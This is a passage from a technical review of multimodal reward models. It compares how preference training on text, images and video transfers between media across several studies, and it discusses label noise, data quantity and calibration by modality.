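When ties are counted, the reward model calls a tie if two scores are closer than a threshold, and Jin and colleagues report the accuracy at whichever threshold works best. For video, the best threshold produces almost no ties. The published percentages imply that the model trained on everything got 339 video items right, both among the 466 items with a winner and among all 529. On all three media, guessing would therefore score about 44% with ties counted.

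So the model trained only on text judged videos at about chance level. It scores slightly higher than the untrained model when ties are counted (43.9% against 39.7%), but 11 points lower when they are left out. The untrained model answered in words and could call any pair a tie.

### Transfer and interference

Training a reward model to judge written answers about images helped it judge plain text as much as training on text did, but didn't help it judge generated images. The useful division seems to be between judging writing and judging pictures, whether or not the prompt contains an image. The many other models that Jin and colleagues tested fit this pattern. Models that were good at judging writing about one medium tended to be good at judging writing about the others, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between tasks. Correlations between the tasks of judging generated images, videos and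 3D objects were mostly 0.7 to 0.8.

The model also improved on some types of media for which it had no training pairs. Training on images and videos raised its accuracy on 3D objects from 54.9% to 77.3%, excluding ties. The model received each object as a set of pictures, which makes this improvement less surprising.

There is little sign of interference between text, images and video. When about 236,000 pairs of written responses were added to the image and video training data, the model got four fewer video items right out of 529. When it was trained on all the data instead of text alone, it got about four more text items right out of 417. Differences this small could easily be chance, especially because the benchmark reuses the same outputs with different criteria. Counting each criterion as a separate item, there are 509 image items, but they come from only about 67 pairs of images.

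Jin and colleagues conclude that a model trained on mixed data generalises much better than one trained on data from a single medium. This is true of the average over nine tasks, because a model trained on any of the partial datasets does little better than guessing on some tasks. On any one task, though, the mixed-data model is only about as good as the best model trained on partial data. Developers can use it instead of maintaining several reward models, but it doesn't judge text, images and video noticeably better than those models would.

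Written criteria mattered more than any mixture of media in the training data. Removing the training pairs that came with criteria reduced accuracy on text from 75.3% to 54.9%, but reduced accuracy on video by only 3 points. A reward model that has learned what people generally like does badly when responses must be judged by a different criterion.

### Why this can't separate noise from quantity

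The reward model did better on video than on images in every run that included both, even though video had a sixth as many pairs. If noisy labels limited the model, one might have expected its worst results to be on video.

The benchmark's pairs probably explain this. PickScore, which was trained only on images and scores each frame separately, was right on 76.0% of the video items with a winner, more than the model trained on everything. The videos come from GenAI-Bench, where knowing which generator made each video is enough to predict about three quarters of people's choices. Frame quality may be enough to pick most winners, so a model that had learned little about motion could still score well.

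The training runs don't vary label noise and quantity separately either. Images and videos always appear together, and no run uses equal numbers of pairs from each medium. The labels also come from different sources. Over 83,000 pairs are from RLAIF-V, which uses AI feedback, so the reliability of human annotators doesn't directly affect them. To separate the effects of noise and quantity, researchers would need the same number of pairs in each medium and several human labels for each pair. They could then train on either one label or the majority label for each pair, which would change the noise but not the quantity.

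### Images and video together

Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, found larger benefits from joint training. They trained their reward model, UnifiedReward, on about 236,000 examples covering generated images, generated videos, written answers about images, and written answers about videos. It has no text-only task. The team taught a general model to write its verdict in words, as either a comparison or a rating, instead of adding a layer that produces a score.

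| Training data | Images, GenAI-Bench (%) | Video, GenAI-Bench (%) | Video, VideoGen-RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 51.4 | 50.2 |
| Generated outputs in the tested medium only | 64.0 | 69.4 | 62.4 |
| Generated images and videos | 67.6 | 73.6 | 70.7 |
| All four kinds | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |

These figures leave out ties. Adding images raised accuracy on video by 4 to 8 points. Omni-Reward's experiment couldn't detect this kind of transfer because it had no run on video alone.

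A model with more data also trains for longer, so the team repeated the single-task data until the single-task models had trained for as many steps as the model with more data. This raised the single-task models only to 65.0% on images and 63.1% on video. (The paper labels the video column GenAI-Bench, but the figures match VideoGen-RewardBench.) Longer training therefore explains little of the gain. The control doesn't show whether an equal number of new video examples would have helped more than examples from other tasks.

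Written answers also helped UnifiedReward, but they didn't improve Omni-Reward's results on generated video. One possible reason is that UnifiedReward's written answers include 51,000 examples about videos, while Omni-Reward had none. The difference could also come from asking for verdicts in words or from the test pairs.

Wang and colleagues then looked for interference directly, by changing how many examples of each kind they used:

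| Generated videos | Each of the other three kinds | Accuracy on video (%) | Accuracy on images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 71.5 | 62.1 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 69.8 | 66.0 |
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 72.0 | 66.4 |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 72.9 | 66.9 |

Accuracy on video fell by 1.7 points as the other data grew, and recovered when Wang and colleagues added more videos. They take this as evidence that training on other tasks can reduce accuracy on a task with little data. The effect is small and each mixture has only one figure, but it is a reason to worry about Omni-Reward's mix, which has about 26 non-video pairs for every video pair.

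The first row nearly holds quantity constant, and video still scores higher than images. The two tests use different pairs, so this isn't evidence that video labels are cleaner.

More video data may also explain why UnifiedReward beat Jin and colleagues' own model on the video part of their benchmark. UnifiedReward was right on 79.8% of the video items with a winner, against 72.8% for their model. It was trained on about 67,000 examples of generated video, over five times as many as their model, although the two also build on different general models. On text, where UnifiedReward had no training examples, it scored 68.6% against their model's 85.8%.

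### Starting from text

If text has the cleanest and most plentiful labels, a reward model could learn to judge text first. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) train a model this way, in stages, partly because they consider video preference data noisy and scarce. They start with a model that can read images and video, and train it on 400,000 text preferences. The model writes out its reasoning and picks the response it judges better, and reinforcement learning rewards it when its choice matches the label.

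The second stage uses 20,000 examples involving images and videos, but replaces each image or video with a caption written by GPT-5, so the model trains on the new tasks while still working with text. It then learns to write a caption itself before judging. In the final stage, it trains on another 20,000 examples with the real images and videos.

| Test | Same visual data, no text stage (%) | MSRL (%) |
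|---|---|---|
| Written answers about images (VL-RewardBench) | 66.6 | 75.9 |
| Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Generated video (GenAI-Bench) | 68.3 | 81.4 |
| Generated video (VideoGen-RewardBench) | 78.2 | 80.1 |

These results are for the 8-billion-parameter version. The 13-point gain on generated video probably overstates MSRL's benefit, because the comparison model scored lower there than its 4-billion-parameter counterpart, which scored 75.9%. At the smaller size, MSRL gained 4.7 points.

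To find out which stage mattered, the team left out one stage at a time. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 75.9% to 68.8% without the text stage, but only to 72.6% without the final visual stage. Text preferences evidently help a model judge answers about images. But this test involves judging writing, and the team didn't repeat it for generated images or videos, so the contribution of text is less certain there.

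This is consistent with Omni-Reward's finding that a model trained only on text judged video at about chance level. MSRL's model reasons in words, so it may learn from text how to apply a criterion and weigh two options. The captions then connect that skill to pictures. Omni-Reward's new scoring layer had no such link between text scores and video.

Transfer from visual data to text seems weaker. *BaseReward* (2025) trained one reward model on text alone and another on a larger mix of text and visual data, but the second did no better on two text benchmarks. The paper suggests using one reward model for text and another for prompts that include images.

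### Training without human preferences

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* adds a small layer to a general model and trains it on pairs of original and altered captions. This avoids annotator disagreement, though Li and colleagues used a labelled benchmark to choose which of the general model's layers to read. Training on these pairs gave scores 3 to 5 points higher than training on the same number of pairs from RLAIF-V. The largest version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o.

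Web captions can be wrong too, but the method tolerates some errors. Li and colleagues show in a simplified model that training still ranks the accurate caption first when a share $1-\eta$ of the original captions is wrong. The margin is $\ln(\eta/(1-\eta))$, or 2.2 when 10% of the captions are wrong. The same expression converts label accuracy into a score difference in the illustration.

Removing annotators doesn't solve the problem of transfer between media. When the smallest version, trained only on captions, chose among 12 generated images, its picks passed an automatic check 6.5 percentage points less often than random picks. The team got better results by making pairs for images as well. They changed one detail of a prompt, generated an image from each version with the same random starting point, and treated the image from the original prompt as the better one. A model trained on such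 pairs did about 2.5 points better than random picks, roughly level with CLIP, though the gain over random picks could be chance.

The choice of altered captions also affects what the model learns. Li and colleagues split the captions by whether CLIP could detect the change, and trained one model on each group. The two models got nearly the same score on one general benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%), but differed by 6.4 points on detecting invented details. A mixed-modality reward model could have the same problem if its image pairs emphasise one kind of fault and its video pairs another, though Li and colleagues' work doesn't cover video.

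### Weighting and calibrating by modality

Little published work addresses how to weight or calibrate preference labels according to how reliably people judge each medium. The closest methods deal with noisy data in general, with groups of people, or with a single medium, as when Zhai and colleagues relabelled disputed videos.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a weight for every training example. The developer supplies a small, carefully labelled target set. All weights start equal, and the method calculates how a small change to each one would affect the trained reward model's loss on the target set. It then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss and repeats the process. A simple formula can also predict an example's weight from its features, so new data don't require starting again.

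Driss and colleagues tested this on text. With about 156,000 preferences from users of the comparison site Arena, learned weights lowered the loss on science, mathematics and coding questions by 15%, to 0.578. This implies a loss of about 0.68 for unweighted training, hardly better than the 0.69 that a model gets by scoring everything equally. The method could use the medium as one of its features, but it would need reliable target labels for images and video, which are scarce. If the target set were mostly text, the method would favour whatever helps on text.

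*Labels have Human Values* (2026) instead gives each group of annotators' values its own learned temperature in the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer could do the same for each medium, but if every training pair compares two outputs in the same medium, the data can't determine the temperatures. For example, doubling the video temperature and all the video scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The developer would also need data that puts scores for different media on the same scale, such as pairs in which people compare a video with a written answer, or a common set of ratings for how useful an output is.

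Existing reward models don't score on a common scale. *RewardVerse* (2026) compared six of them with human ratings of videos, after converting all scores to a range of 1 to 5. VideoReward gave mostly low scores, VisionReward gave many high ones, and UnifiedReward's scores clustered around a few values. Wang and colleagues trained UnifiedReward on ratings from datasets with different scales and chose not to standardise the scales.

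It isn't clear whether video labels should count for more or less in training. They are noisy, so there is reason to trust each one less, but the Bradley–Terry loss already fits smaller score differences when labels conflict, and reducing their weight as well could make the signal too weak. They are also scarce, which is a reason to give them more weight, and UnifiedReward did better on video when video made up more of the data. Repeating the same few noisy labels isn't equivalent to collecting new ones, though, because a reward model can memorise the mistakes.
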